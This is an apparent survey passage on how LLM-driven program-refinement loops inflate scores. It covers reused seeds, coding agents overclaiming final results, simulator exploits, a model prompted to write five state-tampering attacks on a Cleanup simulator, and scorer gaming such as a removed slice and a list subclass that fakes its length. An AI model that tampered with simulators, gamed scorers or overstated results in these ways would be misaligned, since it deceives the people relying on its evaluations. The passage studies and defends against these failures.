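- One bit per round, saying only whether the new program beat the old one, gives 44 points.
- The number of wins out of 100 has 101 possible values, or about 6.7 bits. The margin is then 108 points, which is more than the whole scale.

Full traces make the bound useless because adding seeds no longer tightens it. If the model receives $c$ bits about every episode, then $b = cn$, and the $n$ in the numerator cancels the $n$ in the denominator. Even three bits per episode, returned once, push the margin for the next program above 100 points, however many seeds there are. A tick-by-tick trace of one Pong game holds far more than three bits.

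Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, applies the same count to a loop in which language models speed up programs for graphics processors. The loop ran for ten rounds and scored each candidate on three configurations, such as input sizes. With so few configurations, even one bit of feedback per round would make the bound vacuous. Certifying the final score to within a tenth of its range would take about 530 configurations with one-bit feedback and about 67,000 with the detailed feedback that the loop returned. Gallego also proves that the bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor if programs can recognise groups of instances. In that case, a reviser that learns only which of two programs scored higher can inflate its score by an amount of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ without changing its true average. The proofs are checked in Lean, except for two classical inequalities that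 they assume.

### What a useless bound leaves open

When the bound is vacuous, the development score guarantees nothing, but the program may still be good. The edit that made the Pong paddle aim ahead drew on thousands of bits but produced a rule that works in every game. The bound doesn't reflect this because it has to cover the worst possible reviser, including one that copies every trace into the code.

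Results from ordinary machine learning also give some reason for optimism. Blum and Hardt examined a Kaggle contest in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions against a public set of 3,600 photographs. The leading entries did slightly better on the hidden private set than on the public one, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) points to a similar result for image classifiers. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on a new test set for CIFAR-10 and by 11–14% on one for ImageNet, but mostly because the new pictures differed from the old ones, not because years of reuse had led to overfitting on the original test sets. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) finds no overtuning in about 60% of automatic searches over a learning algorithm's settings.

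These cases are much easier than most refinement loops. The standard error of a success rate is at most 0.8 percentage points with 3,600 test items, but it can be as high as 22 points with five. Blum and Hardt also suggest that contestants avoid much of the harm by using the leaderboard only to check whether a new entry clearly beats their best one, which reveals little about the data. A model that reads five complete game traces before each edit gets much more information about the episodes it is scored on.

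Their remedy, the Ladder, releases a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Most rounds then add no branch to the tree, and the error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Dwork and colleagues propose a related method, Thresholdout, which gives the analyst free use of one data set and checks the results against a second. If a result also holds on the second set, the software only confirms this, which reveals one bit. Otherwise, it releases a value with noise deliberately added.

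A refinement loop could use this split by showing the model traces from one panel of seeds and keeping a second panel only for confirming improvements. The model would still have the traces it needs for debugging. However, the loop would have to run extra episodes, and if a revision failed on the second panel, the model would not be shown what went wrong.

### How large the inflation gets

Hu and Tang measured the effect in loops where small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. The tasks were classifying questions (TREC), classifying requests from bank customers (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). In each round the model wrote four new instructions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small set of items, which was the same in every round. They also scored the results on 600 items that the loop never used.

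After 20 rounds, measured accuracy in the loops that selected on 16 items was 13 to 20 points higher than real accuracy, depending on the task and model. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77, measured accuracy in the 16-item loops rose by 12.5 points, while real accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

The first rewrite of a crude instruction often helped, but after that only 4 to 39% of proposals were real improvements. When a newer Qwen model started from an already good instruction, the reported gains from the 16-item loops were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but the real changes were −2.2 and 0.0. A refinement loop for policy programs is in the same position once it has fixed the obvious bugs, and it may then run for many more rounds.

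Hu and Tang tested no agents and no code, so it is uncertain how far the numbers apply to policy code. An episode's return can also contain more information than a right or wrong answer, and one general bug fix may improve play on every seed. On the other hand, many policy loops use fewer than 16 episodes, and randomness within an episode adds further noise.

Stricter rules for accepting a change did not help the loops. One rule used half of the items to choose a candidate and kept it only if it also won on the other half. Over whole runs, this rule finished 1.6 points behind simply keeping any candidate that scored higher, a difference within the noise. Such rules reject some false improvements, but they also reject real ones and have less data for each decision. Increasing the number of items raised the real gains on TREC but not on GSM8K.

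### What coding agents do when they choose their own tests

The closest evidence on policy programs comes from Gauntlet, a protocol for studying how coding agents develop them. An agent receives a description of a game, an interface that returns raw observations and accepts actions, and an empty policy file. It works alone in one long session and decides which experiments to run, which seeds to test and when to stop. The protocol then freezes the finished program and tests it on 80 hidden seeds. The study also replayed more than 5,000 earlier versions to compare what an agent believed about its program at various points with how good the program was.

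Most of what the agents learned from their development episodes generalized beyond them. Agents that could play the game had success rates on the hidden exams 10 to 78 percentage points higher than agents that had to write a program without playing. Some of the StarCraft II programs beat every built-in opponent that plays by the rules, and those from the newest models also beat the strongest opponent that cheats.

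Their final checks were much weaker. In 65 of 91 sessions, the agent shipped its program without testing it on any fresh seed. For seven of the nine models other than OpenAI's Astra, the last evaluation typically repeated an unchanged program, mostly on seeds the agent had already used. Reusing a seed this way could only repeat a known result, because the same program on the same seed produced the same game. Astra, by contrast, never stopped after a failed check, but edited the program and tested it again each time. In some sessions, the agent also read the game's source code, a separate problem that fresh seeds don't address.

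The agents' final claims were usually too optimistic, exceeding the exam result in 10 of 12 cases in one comparison and 8 of 9 in another. If overstating and understating were equally likely, each comparison would show this many overstatements or more about 2% of the time.

The measurements that agents took during development, however, showed no consistent optimistic bias, so working on a small set of seeds did not by itself push every score upwards. An ordinary mid-session test may score a program too high or too low, and the agent sees both kinds of result. For its final claim, though, an agent can choose which result to quote and can stop soon after a good one. This explanation for the inflated claims fits the selection argument, but Gauntlet's figures don't prove it. The figures do count against treating the worst-case bound as a forecast, because the agents saw far more feedback than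 the bound allows and their running scores still gave a fair picture on the whole.

The winner's curse also affected the designers' own analysis. Among the frozen versions, a session's "best checkpoint" had an apparent advantage of 0.05, but much of this came from using the same results to pick the best version and to measure it. Cross-fitting avoids this problem by choosing the best version on one part of the seeds, scoring it on the rest, and then swapping the parts. With cross-fitting, the advantage fell to 0.01. An agent that had saved every version and shipped the apparent best would have gained much less than the raw scores suggested.

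### Refreshing the development seeds

If reused seeds mislead an agent, new ones should lead to better programs. Gauntlet tested this by pausing sessions partway through and splitting each into two branches with identical histories. One branch kept its existing panel of validation seeds, and the other received a new panel drawn in the same way. The agent was not told which branch it was in. Both branches had equal limits and ran until they stopped by themselves, and both finished programs were evaluated on the same hidden exam.

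| Model | Exam score at the split, out of 80 | Completed pairs | Effect of fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 37.6 on average | 9 of 12 | +12.4 points (95% interval +4.6 to +20.1) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80 (median) | 12 of 12 | No clear effect |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 to 37 | 8 | No clear effect (95% interval −8.5 to +2.5) |

With Fable 5, the branch with fresh seeds won all nine completed pairs. A sweep in either direction would occur by chance about once in 256 experiments. But the designers had started twelve pairs. If that branch had lost the three unfinished pairs, it would have won nine of twelve, and a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The average gain of 12.4 points, or about ten more seeds solved out of 80, also excludes the unfinished pairs.

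The two results without a clear effect have plausible explanations. Most of the Opus 5 programs had already solved the whole exam when the sessions split, so the designers compared them on a preregistered second measure, where the difference was 0.01, well within the noise. Sonnet 5 had plenty of room to improve, but three branches in each arm never ran the validator, so fresh seeds could not have helped them. These explanations came after the results, so the firm finding is limited to one model in one game.

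Even there, it is unclear why the fresh panel helped. It may have stopped the agent from trusting a lucky score. It also gave the agent new situations, and so new bugs to fix, which would help even if the old scores had been accurate. An experimenter could separate these effects by giving one branch new scores without traces and another new traces without scores.

Hu and Tang tried redrawing the items in every round and found no increase in the final gain, although they tried this in only one setting with three runs. They had reason to expect a benefit because of a problem they call lock-in. Once a lucky candidate becomes the current version, later candidates have to beat its inflated score on the same items, so a real improvement can lose to it. New items remove this advantage, provided the loop also rescores the old version. Otherwise a new program might win only because its panel was easier.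 Rescoring roughly doubles the number of episodes when each round produces one candidate. Running both programs on the same new seeds at least cancels out the differences in difficulty between panels.

### Reporting the best episode

Choosing which score to publish can add another layer of selection. In their Atari experiments, Ahmed and colleagues take the best episode score from each run and report the median over three runs per game. Each run has 20 episodes, and each version of the program plays only one. A program's published score therefore comes from the same single episode used to select it.

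Keeping the best program is sensible because later revisions often make it worse, but its winning score tends to overestimate how well it plays. If all 20 versions were equally good and their episode scores varied with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of the 20 would still score about 9 points above their shared average. Taking the median over three runs doesn't remove this bias, because each of the three scores is already a maximum.

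Some of their gains, such as the jump in Pong once the paddle aimed ahead, are clearly too large to come from that kind of luck. Ahmed and colleagues also gave the Flappy Bird programs a better test by rerunning the three winners, unchanged, after altering the game's physics or obstacles. All three survived the full 20,000 steps under four of the eight alterations, including stronger gravity and a narrower gap between the pipes. An Atari score that beats a rival method by a few points has no such support. It might shrink on a second run, and one episode isn't enough to estimate by how much.

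In earlier work on reinforcement learning, Machado and colleagues warned that the best score seen during training is a biased estimate and recommended a second, independent evaluation of the chosen policy. *ChainerRL* (2019), which describes a software library for reproducing published results, calls the highest average among the evaluations made during training "best-eval" and the same policy's score when evaluated again "re-eval". Under either convention, evaluating more often gives a researcher more versions to choose from and more chances of a lucky score, but that luck directly raises the published score only under best-eval.

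Reporting only the best of several results can change which method appears to win. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) examines CURL, a method whose reported scores were the maximum over ten evaluations during training. When scored the same way, DER, the older method that CURL had been compared with, scored far above CURL's published results. Much of another method's apparent lead over DER, that of SUNRISE, came from choosing the best of eight settings separately for each game.

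According to the 2021 paper, if the maximum is reported because a user could also run the search many times and keep the best result, the method under test is the whole batch of runs, and one batch gives only one measurement of it. The user also keeps only the program, not the lucky episode. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar distinction for searches over prompts and programs, where the highest score on reused test items can overstate how well the full procedure, including the search, would do on fresh data.

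A second evaluation of a policy program takes little compute. The selected program can play another hundred episodes without calling a language model, and the simulator will usually take longer to run than the program. The new average is unbiased as long as nobody uses it to pick a different program, but it needs enough episodes to be precise. In Hu and Tang's 16-item loops, scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused items removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. Detecting a real gain of a few points would still have taken several hundred items.

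## Exploiting the simulator

Fresh episodes correct for luck, but not for a bug or an unguarded opening in the simulator, because old and new episodes share it.

### Knowledge, hidden state and tampering

Three different programs can solve FourRooms, a maze of four connected rooms in which the agent sees only a 7-by-7 patch of cells. The first relies on the rule that every inner wall has exactly one opening. The second reads the whole map from the simulator's memory and follows the shortest route. The third deletes the walls and walks straight to the goal. All three reach the goal on every seed, so their success rates don't distinguish them.

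Only the program that uses the one-opening rule solves the task as designed, since it still has to find the openings with its limited view. The program that reads the map skips the exploration that the limited view requires, and it would fail on any system that supplies only the official observations. The program that removes walls solves a different task from FourRooms.

These verdicts depend on what the designer intended as well as on the code. Gallego deliberately gives programs for Gathering and Cleanup the full state of the game, and Weng's Breakout program could read the console's memory because the experiment offered it as an input. Garnier and colleagues do not let an agent try out moves on a copy of the simulator, because they compare its programs with neural policies that have no such copy, but Gallego's Craftax study lets a coding agent restore saved moments of the game while it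 develops a program. Even exploiting a bug can be acceptable, since a gait that depends on a physics error is useless to a designer who wants a robot to walk but useful to a developer looking for errors in the simulator.

One way to make the distinction precise is to compare two simulators. Let $M$ be the simulator as it actually runs and $M^*$ the simulator that the designer intended. The part of a program's average return that comes from the difference between them is

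$$J_M(\pi) - J_{M^*}(\pi).$$

This is zero for the program with the one-opening rule but large for the wall remover, since $M^*$ does not let a program delete walls. There is usually no working copy of $M^*$, but a designer who finds a fault in the simulator can fix it and rerun the frozen program to see how much of the score came from that fault.

### What agents gain from reading the source code

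Zhang and colleagues compared coding agents that could read an environment's source with agents that had only a task description and a guide to the interface. Both groups used Codex with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and their finished programs received the same observations. In battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, each unit ran its own copy of the program in a separate process, with access only to what that unit could see, its legal actions and its previous action. The software withheld the map's name and the step number.

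In the eight online tasks where access to the source raised the score, the gain was usually small. On the four StarCraft maps, the average win rate was 96.2% with access and 91.5% without. The largest difference was in BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot has to walk without falling. Programs averaged 295.6 with access and 236.0 without. But each group had only three runs, and the scores without access had a standard deviation of 79, so chance could explain the gap.

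The evidence is stronger for Kitchen, where a simulated robot arm must do four jobs, such as opening a microwave and moving a kettle. The agents never ran this simulator. They wrote programs from recorded attempts, and the researchers then ran each frozen program on the same 100 seeds, so selection on those seeds could not inflate the scores. On the data set with few successful recordings, programs written with source access finished all four jobs in 92.3% of episodes, versus 3.0% for programs written without it. The recorded rewards show that a job is done but not which one. The source code gives the position each object must reach for its job to count as done, which let the agent sort the recordings by object.

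That is legitimate knowledge of the task. The same lines of code also show how far an object can be from its target position and still count. A program that always stopped at that limit would come close to gaming the scorer.

Zhang and colleagues report no program that exploited a simulator bug, but the StarCraft programs they publish rely heavily on details of the benchmark. The software withheld the map's name, but one program identifies the map from the length of the observation, which is 48 numbers on one map, 85 on another and 136 on a third. It tracks the step number by counting its own calls. On the map it was selected for, it sends its melee units north for six steps and then east for eight, whatever the enemy does. Another program has a rule that applies only to marine number 5 on step 4.

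None of this tampers with the simulator or uses forbidden information. It presumably works because every battle on a map starts from the same formation. It counts as hardcoding only if the designer wants the program to handle other formations too, but it does make the programs fragile. When the researchers changed the number of units, the observation changed length, and the programs written for the eight-marine map could not run.

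A test on the grid game Dynamic Obstacles shows the same dependence. The player has to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles, and in the standard 8-by-8 version everything starts in the same place each time. The programs written for this version always succeeded on it, and they succeeded in 84% of episodes on a 16-by-16 board with fixed starts. On two smaller boards with random starts, they succeeded in only 15% and 19% of episodes. The agent then revised the program once for each board, using the source code but without running the game, and success rose to 100% on all three. Programs could therefore solve the new boards, but the random starts may not explain the whole loss, because the boards with random starts also differed in size.

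The result doesn't show that reading the source makes programs more fragile, because the researchers ran this test only on programs written with access to the source. An agent that reads the source can see that the starting positions never change, but an agent without it could notice the same thing after a few episodes.

A simulator can also reveal information that a test is meant to hide. In another test, the researchers shortened the StarCraft units' sight from 9 to 5, but weapons kept a range of 6, and the list of legal actions still included attacks on enemies up to that distance. The list could reveal an enemy that the unit could not see. The published programs for the three maps in this test consider only visible enemies, so they gained nothing from this. A program that attacked any target on the list could have done better than the shortened sight allowed, without breaking any rule.

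### Physics faults in evolved and learned agents

Automated searches exploited simulators long before language models wrote policies. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects cases from evolutionary computation, in which software varies designs and keeps those that score best. In Karl Sims's experiments with virtual creatures, the simulator initially calculated motion with Euler's method, which advances time in short steps and treats velocity and force as constant within each step. This worked well for typical motion, but some creatures evolved to exploit the method's errors.

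A weight on a frictionless spring shows where such errors come from. Let $x$ be its position, $v$ its velocity, $\omega$ its natural frequency and $h$ the length of a time step. Euler's method calculates

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + hv, \qquad v_{\text{new}} = v - h\omega^2 x.$$

The simulated spring's energy, which is proportional to $v^2 + \omega^2x^2$, grows by a factor of $1 + h^2\omega^2$ at every step, whereas a real spring's energy would stay constant. For slow motion with $h\omega = 0.01$, it grows by about 10% in 1,000 steps, which is easy to overlook. For a fast vibration with $h\omega = 0.5$, it grows ninefold in ten steps. In such a simulator, a creature that vibrates quickly gains free energy, and a search that rewards speed will favour it.

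Later work on soft robots ran into a similar problem. To save computing time, the simulator estimated how coarsely it could calculate each robot's motion, and the search produced robots that moved by vibrating. In Sims's case, patching the simulator was enough. The creatures then evolved many other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes 26 surprising results from machine learning, several of which involve simulator faults. In a game of hide-and-seek, two teams of neural agents could move boxes, ramps and walls. At first the playing area had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The designers added a boundary and a penalty for leaving the area. Later, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and surf it over to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves forward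 even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders learned to remove ramps from the game by pushing them into a corner at an angle that forced them through the wall.

In early experiments with the StarCraft benchmark that Zhang and colleagues later used, the neural agents raised their scores in a way the researchers had not expected, by learning to leave the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought the battle for them. The designers changed the boundary code to stop this. Dharna and colleagues point out that if the designers had instead penalised the takeover through the reward, the same behaviour would have counted as exploiting a faulty reward. Whether a fault is classed as a simulator fault or a scoring fault can therefore depend on which one the designer chooses to fix.

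Sometimes it's unclear whether there is a fault. Researchers who wanted a simulated humanoid to move in as many ways as possible removed the rule that ended an episode when its torso dropped too low. They measured how much of the time each foot touched the ground and assumed this could not be zero. The robot fell over and learned to glide on its hips, its feet almost never touching the ground. This is useless as a way of walking, but the researchers were collecting unusual gaits.

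Replacing the simulator with real hardware does not remove the problem. In an older experiment, an evolutionary search was supposed to design a circuit that generated a steady 25-kilohertz signal. It produced a radio receiver instead, which scored well by amplifying signals from nearby computers.

### How policy code changes the problem

Most of these agents could affect the simulator only through their actions, and they found its faults by trial and error. This was true even of an agent that could read the simulator's internal state. It learned the shooting game Doom inside a neural network that imitated the game. By moving in certain ways, it stopped the imitation monsters from shooting and put out their fireballs as they formed. That strategy would have failed in the real game.

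A language model can find faults more directly. It might recognise Euler's method in the source code, or recall a known bug from its training data, and then write a motion that exploits it in a single edit. Gallego, Garnier and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues report no such case from an ordinary run, so for now this is only a possibility. But the fact that weaker methods haven't exploited an environment is little evidence that a language model won't. Dharna and colleagues report that in the dungeon game NetHack, an agent trained on a language model's judgements of progress found a loophole that earlier algorithms had missed.

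A policy program may run in the same process as the simulator, where it can alter the game without taking any action in it.

### Attacks on request

Gallego tested this risk in a separate experiment on Cleanup, the game in which apples grow only while a river stays clean. Gallego prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to analyse the environment and write policies that hacked its reward. The model produced five working attacks without further guidance. They worked because the simulator gives each policy the live environment object, `env`, and does not check afterwards whether the policy has changed it.

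The syntax checker can't distinguish Python code that reads the simulator's data from code that changes it. The simulator keeps the agents' positions in a NumPy array, and selecting one agent's row gives access to the simulator's own memory, not a copy. If a program adds a step to that row to plan ahead, it moves the agent in the game. The line that does this may mention only a local variable, so a checker that looked for assignments to `env` would miss it. A model could make this mistake by accident, and if the mistake raised the score, the loop would probably keep it.

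Two of the attacks are state manipulation, which changes facts about the agents, such as their positions. Two are dynamics bypass, which directly changes the pollution or the apples that the rules of the game should control. The fifth is a combination. In each test, agent 0 ran the attack while the other nine agents ran either a simple program that walks to the nearest apple or an optimised program that also cleans the river. Agent 0 earned the following rewards per episode:

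| Agent 0's program | With nine simple agents | With nine optimised agents |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 17 | 104 |
| State manipulation, first attack | 34 | 1,000 |
| State manipulation, second attack | 103 | 103 |
| Dynamics bypass, first attack | 765 | 765 |
| Dynamics bypass, second attack | 999 | 999 |
| Combination | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The maximum reward is 1,000, or one apple per step. Among the simple agents, the first state attack only doubled the reward, because the river was dirty and few apples grew. Among the optimised agents, it reached the maximum because their cleaning let more apples grow. The second state attack removed the other agents from play, which helped against simple competitors but gained nothing when the other agents were keeping the river clean. Dynamics bypass did not depend on the other agents, because it removed the scarcity of apples.

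Dynamics bypass also improved the social measures that Gallego's dense feedback reports to the model, because extra apples or a cleaner river benefit every agent. When one agent used the more powerful of these two attacks alongside nine simple agents, the group's total reward was 5.99 per step. Subtracting the attacker's share leaves about 555 apples for each of the others, compared with about 10 per agent when everyone ran the simple program. If those nine agents did equally well, the equality score would be about 0.93, where 1 is perfectly equal. The best ordinary configuration in Cleanup averaged 0.54 for equality and 2.75 for total reward per step.

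The sustainability measure came to 500.5, about what a steady harvest over 1,000 steps would give. The best ordinary configuration averaged 432.6. These measures all depend on how much the agents collect and when, but not on where the apples came from. A loop that used them as feedback would therefore rank this attack as the best policy so far. More detailed feedback can help a model diagnose why a legitimate policy failed, but here it would only have added evidence that the attack succeeded.

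The model attacked the simulator after Gallego asked it to cheat, and no model did so in the ordinary runs. The two results are not directly comparable because the ordinary runs used different models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only 24 ordinary runs included refinement, each with three revisions. If a model attacked the simulator in 12% of runs, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no attack in 24 independent runs. The experiment shows that the weakness exists and that a capable model can find it when asked. Gallego leaves open whether models would exploit it during ordinary refinement.

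### Safeguards and their costs

Gallego prompted the models to use only the attributes listed as readable by a policy, but no software enforced this. Gallego mentions three stronger measures: read-only access, hashing the state, and running the policy in a separate process.

The simplest way to give a program read-only access to the game's state is to pass it a copy, so that any changes it makes don't affect the game. In Gallego's setup, ten agents act 1,000 times on each of five seeds, so every evaluation would need up to 50,000 copies. Copying takes little time for a small grid but could be slow for a large physics simulation. NumPy can also lock an array without copying it, which helps prevent accidental changes, but a program can often deliberately unlock the array.

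Gallego sees a conflict between security and good play, because the access that lets programs find paths and divide up territory also makes the attacks possible. The conflict seems smaller for these five attacks, because they all involve writing to the state, while finding a path only requires reading the map and the agents' positions. Giving programs a copy of the state would allow the useful ones and block the attacks, as long as no program could reach the original. The conflict is real when the designer also wants to hide part of the state, because a program can't plan around walls that are hidden from it.

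Hashing computes a short fingerprint of the state before and after each call to the policy. If the two differ, the policy has changed the state. The fingerprint has to cover everything that matters, including the random number generator and the reward counters, and computing it takes time at every step. It also detects only writes, so it misses a program that reads the hidden map without changing it.

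Python code can sometimes reach other objects in the same process even without a direct reference to them, so running the program in a separate process gives better protection. The simulator sends observations, the program returns actions, and neither can touch the other's memory. Zhang and colleagues did this for every unit in StarCraft. The messages take time, which matters for programs that need only a few microseconds to choose an action. The designer also has to specify exactly what the program will observe, and that specification can still leak, as in the list of legal attacks.

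A coding agent may be able to edit files and run commands even when the program it writes is isolated. In the offline tasks, Zhang and colleagues let the agent read approved source files but not execute them, and gave the finished program no access to the environment object, the test seed or the network. When they tested agents on tasks with sparse rewards, they also deleted the more informative reward terms from the source so that agents could not read them there.

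Garnier and colleagues restrict the whole search to the public interface of their fluid simulations. An agent may use the official observations, rewards and actions, but it may not modify the simulator, change the reward, read hidden variables or bypass the official controls. Source code checks reject any program that breaks these rules before it runs, and the agent's log records the program as invalid. The agent's step count includes every simulation step, even those in runs that it abandons early, so it can't gain uncounted information by stopping bad runs.

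Even with these limits, the programs beat the best neural policy in eight of thirteen environments, matched it in two and lost in three, using the same number of simulation steps. Garnier and colleagues did not repeat the searches without the limits, so the limits' direct effect on performance is unknown, but one extra test suggests that more information isn't always useful. When they gave programs measurements from the whole flow around a cylinder, the best one scored −0.333, compared with −0.124 for a program that used only the usual sensors. The larger set of measurements may have given the agent too many options to explore.

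Garnier and colleagues warn that without such safeguards, an agent may exploit simulator loopholes, but they did not measure this. Their source checks may miss some of the same things as Gallego's. They also recommend that researchers report rejected programs, which would help show how often agents break the rules without being asked to.

A public interface cannot stop an agent from surfing on a box, because every action involved is legal. The designer has to find the fault and repair the simulator, which can also increase computing time. In the spring example, halving the time step roughly halves the rate at which energy grows but doubles the computing time. A better fix is to calculate the new velocity first and use it to update the position. This keeps the energy within bounds with no extra computing time, if the steps are short enough.

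## Gaming scorers and test suites

Even when the simulator is sound, a program can get an inflated score if the scorer doesn't check that the program did the whole task. Most documented gaming in ordinary runs is of this kind. The cases come from algorithm search and software engineering, not games or robotics, but the refinement loop is much the same.

### A cache policy that discarded nothing

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the case closest to a policy program. As a language model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word). With long prompts, this cache can take up as much memory as the model itself, so researchers write eviction policies that decide which tokens to drop. Here the policy is an ordinary program that receives 17 measurements of each token,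 such as how much attention it gets from recent tokens, and returns the positions of the tokens to keep. It selects them all at once, whereas a game policy acts step by step.

The search used OpenEvolve, open-source software that keeps a population of programs and prompts a language model to edit the better ones. The scorer applied each program to the cache of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, then measured the model's performance on RULER, a set of 13 tasks about long texts. With its full cache, the model scored 95.7.

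Two of four 500-round runs ended with programs that scored 95.6, even though they were supposed to discard 88% of the cache. That was suspiciously close to the uncompressed score, so the researchers looked at which tokens the programs kept. They kept all of them. The language model had changed one line:

```python
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]   # before
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)        # after
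```

The function `argpartition` reorders the token positions so that the `k` highest-scoring ones come last, and `[-k:]` keeps only those. Without that slice, the program returns every position in a new order. For a prompt of 4,096 tokens and a budget of 12%, it should have returned 491 positions but returned all 4,096. The surrounding software kept every position the program returned, and the scorer never checked the length of the list against the budget.

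Poudel and colleagues added that check and restored the slice in both programs, which then scored 68.2 and 27.0. The best legitimate policy from the project scored 84.6, and the human-designed method ChunkKV scored 69.2. The exploit had hidden a 41-point difference between two programs that looked equally good. More test data would not have revealed it, because a program that keeps everything does well on any text. The search used only a small sample of RULER, but the 95.6 came from the full benchmark.

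The same thing happened in a separate run of 1,500 rounds, although markers in the file placed the selection code outside the region the model was supposed to edit. OpenEvolve's default prompt did not mention the markers, and the software that applied the model's edits did not enforce them. The scorer in this run did not check the number of tokens either. At round 1,264, a new best program scored 95.6, and inspection showed that the slice was missing again. Poudel and colleagues discarded this program without rescoring it and instead reported one from round 1,073, which had scored 90.7 before the search dropped it.

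The edit may well have been accidental each time, since it deletes only five characters and the 1,500-round run used a fairly small Qwen model with its reasoning switched off. The scorer then gave the resulting program the highest score of the run.

### How selection spreads an exploit

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, show how far one such program can spread. They took logs of three search strategies on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 rounds for each combination, and checked whether the leading programs had done the job. For three of the five tasks, the scorer had accepted programs that skipped most of it:

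| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling database transactions | A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Sending data between clouds (Cloudcast) | A plan that delivered no data | 2 of 113 |
| Sending data between clouds (Cloudcast) | A working plan that understated its own price | 2 of 113 |
| Serving language models (PRISM) | A server that answered 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
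| Packing circles in a square | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn triangle problem | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

The two geometry scorers check the program's output themselves. In the scheduling task, the goal is high throughput, or many transactions per unit of time. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which studies the same task, treats this as equivalent to minimising the schedule's total time. This holds only if every schedule contains the same number of transactions, since a schedule with only three would finish almost at once.

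Even a few exploits can distort a comparison of strategies, because researchers usually keep the best of many runs. If 3 of 120 runs contain an exploit, 40 runs at that rate have about a 64% chance of containing at least one, and the exploit will have the top score. This happened to two of the three strategies, so the apparent ranking of the strategies on this task came from a missing check. AdaEvolve appeared to beat independent sampling, in which the model writes every program afresh from the task description, by a factor of 5.06, but after the audit the factor was 1.02. OpenEvolve's factor fell from 1.14 to 1.02, and that of the third strategy, which had no exploits, stayed at 1.04.

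Within a run, selection spreads an exploit to more programs. A program that uses the exploit outscores every legitimate program, so the software often chooses it as the parent for the next edit. The model changes something else in the code, the exploit usually remains, and the new program replaces a legitimate one in the archive. In the worst scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and over a third of all candidates had the score it produces.

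A simple calculation gives an idea of the speed. Suppose an archive holds 40 programs, one of them an exploit, and that every child of an exploit is also an exploit and replaces an honest program. If the software picks parents at random, the chance that the next child is an exploit is $x/40$ when there are $x$ exploits, so they fill the archive after an average of

$$\sum_{x=1}^{39} \frac{40}{x} \approx 170 \text{ rounds}.$$

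If the software picks the top scorer half the time and a random program otherwise, the average falls to about 54 rounds. Some policy loops keep no archive and only revise their single best program, so every version after the exploit descends from it.

This makes recovery harder than fixing the scorer. The 69 programs differ in their text, so a researcher who reads the top ten might take them for ten independent confirmations of a good result. Oved and colleagues had to drop three scheduling runs because the upper part of each archive contained only programs that used the exploit. Programs without the exploit can't regain their places by score. In the cache search, a policy that discards 88% of the tokens will rarely score higher than one that discards none. The practical remedy is to go back to a version from before the exploit appeared, which is possible only if one was saved.

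Whether a search finds a given gap also depends on the model. The main runs used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. When Oved and colleagues repeated the systems tasks with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winning schedules they examined contained every transaction, but three winning Cloudcast plans misstated their price.

The Cloudcast price exploit is also harder to catch than a missing transaction. The simulator calculated the cost from the prices listed in the submitted plan instead of the prices in the network it had supplied, so rerunning the program produced the same false cost. Only comparing the two sets of prices revealed the exploit.

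### When the model cannot edit the scorer

A program can game a scorer without modifying the scorer's code, by manipulating what it receives. In AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, the user supplies an evaluation function that the system can't modify. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months, and found reward hacking was a frequent failure. One participant described a program that created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length.

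Python makes this easy. Suppose the task is to find as many points as possible such that every pair satisfies some condition. The scorer loops over the points to check each pair, then uses `len(points)` as the score. A program could return its points in an object like this:

```python
class Points(list):
    def __len__(self):
        return 1_000_000
```

If the object contains three valid points, the loop finds three, but the score is a million. The program has redefined an operation that the scorer relies on, while leaving the scorer's code intact. If the scorer first copied the coordinates into its own list, it would count three.

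AlphaEvolve's interface includes a critique agent, a language model that has a list of known tricks and inspects each experiment before it starts. It caught common problems, but new ones still emerged during the search. The mathematicians therefore tended to start with short runs, look at the scores and at pictures of the objects the programs had built, fix the evaluation function and start again. One said that closing the loopholes takes a lot of effort. The study is based mainly on interviews and messages, so it shows that gaming was a regular nuisance for expert users but not what share of the 2,300 experiments it affected.

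### Restricting what the model may edit

Cheng and colleagues tried three search frameworks, including OpenEvolve, on ten problems from computer systems research. A model can return either a complete new file or a diff, which lists specific replacements. They observed that full rewrites made gaming more frequent and more subtle, and they recommend limiting how much of a file the model can change.

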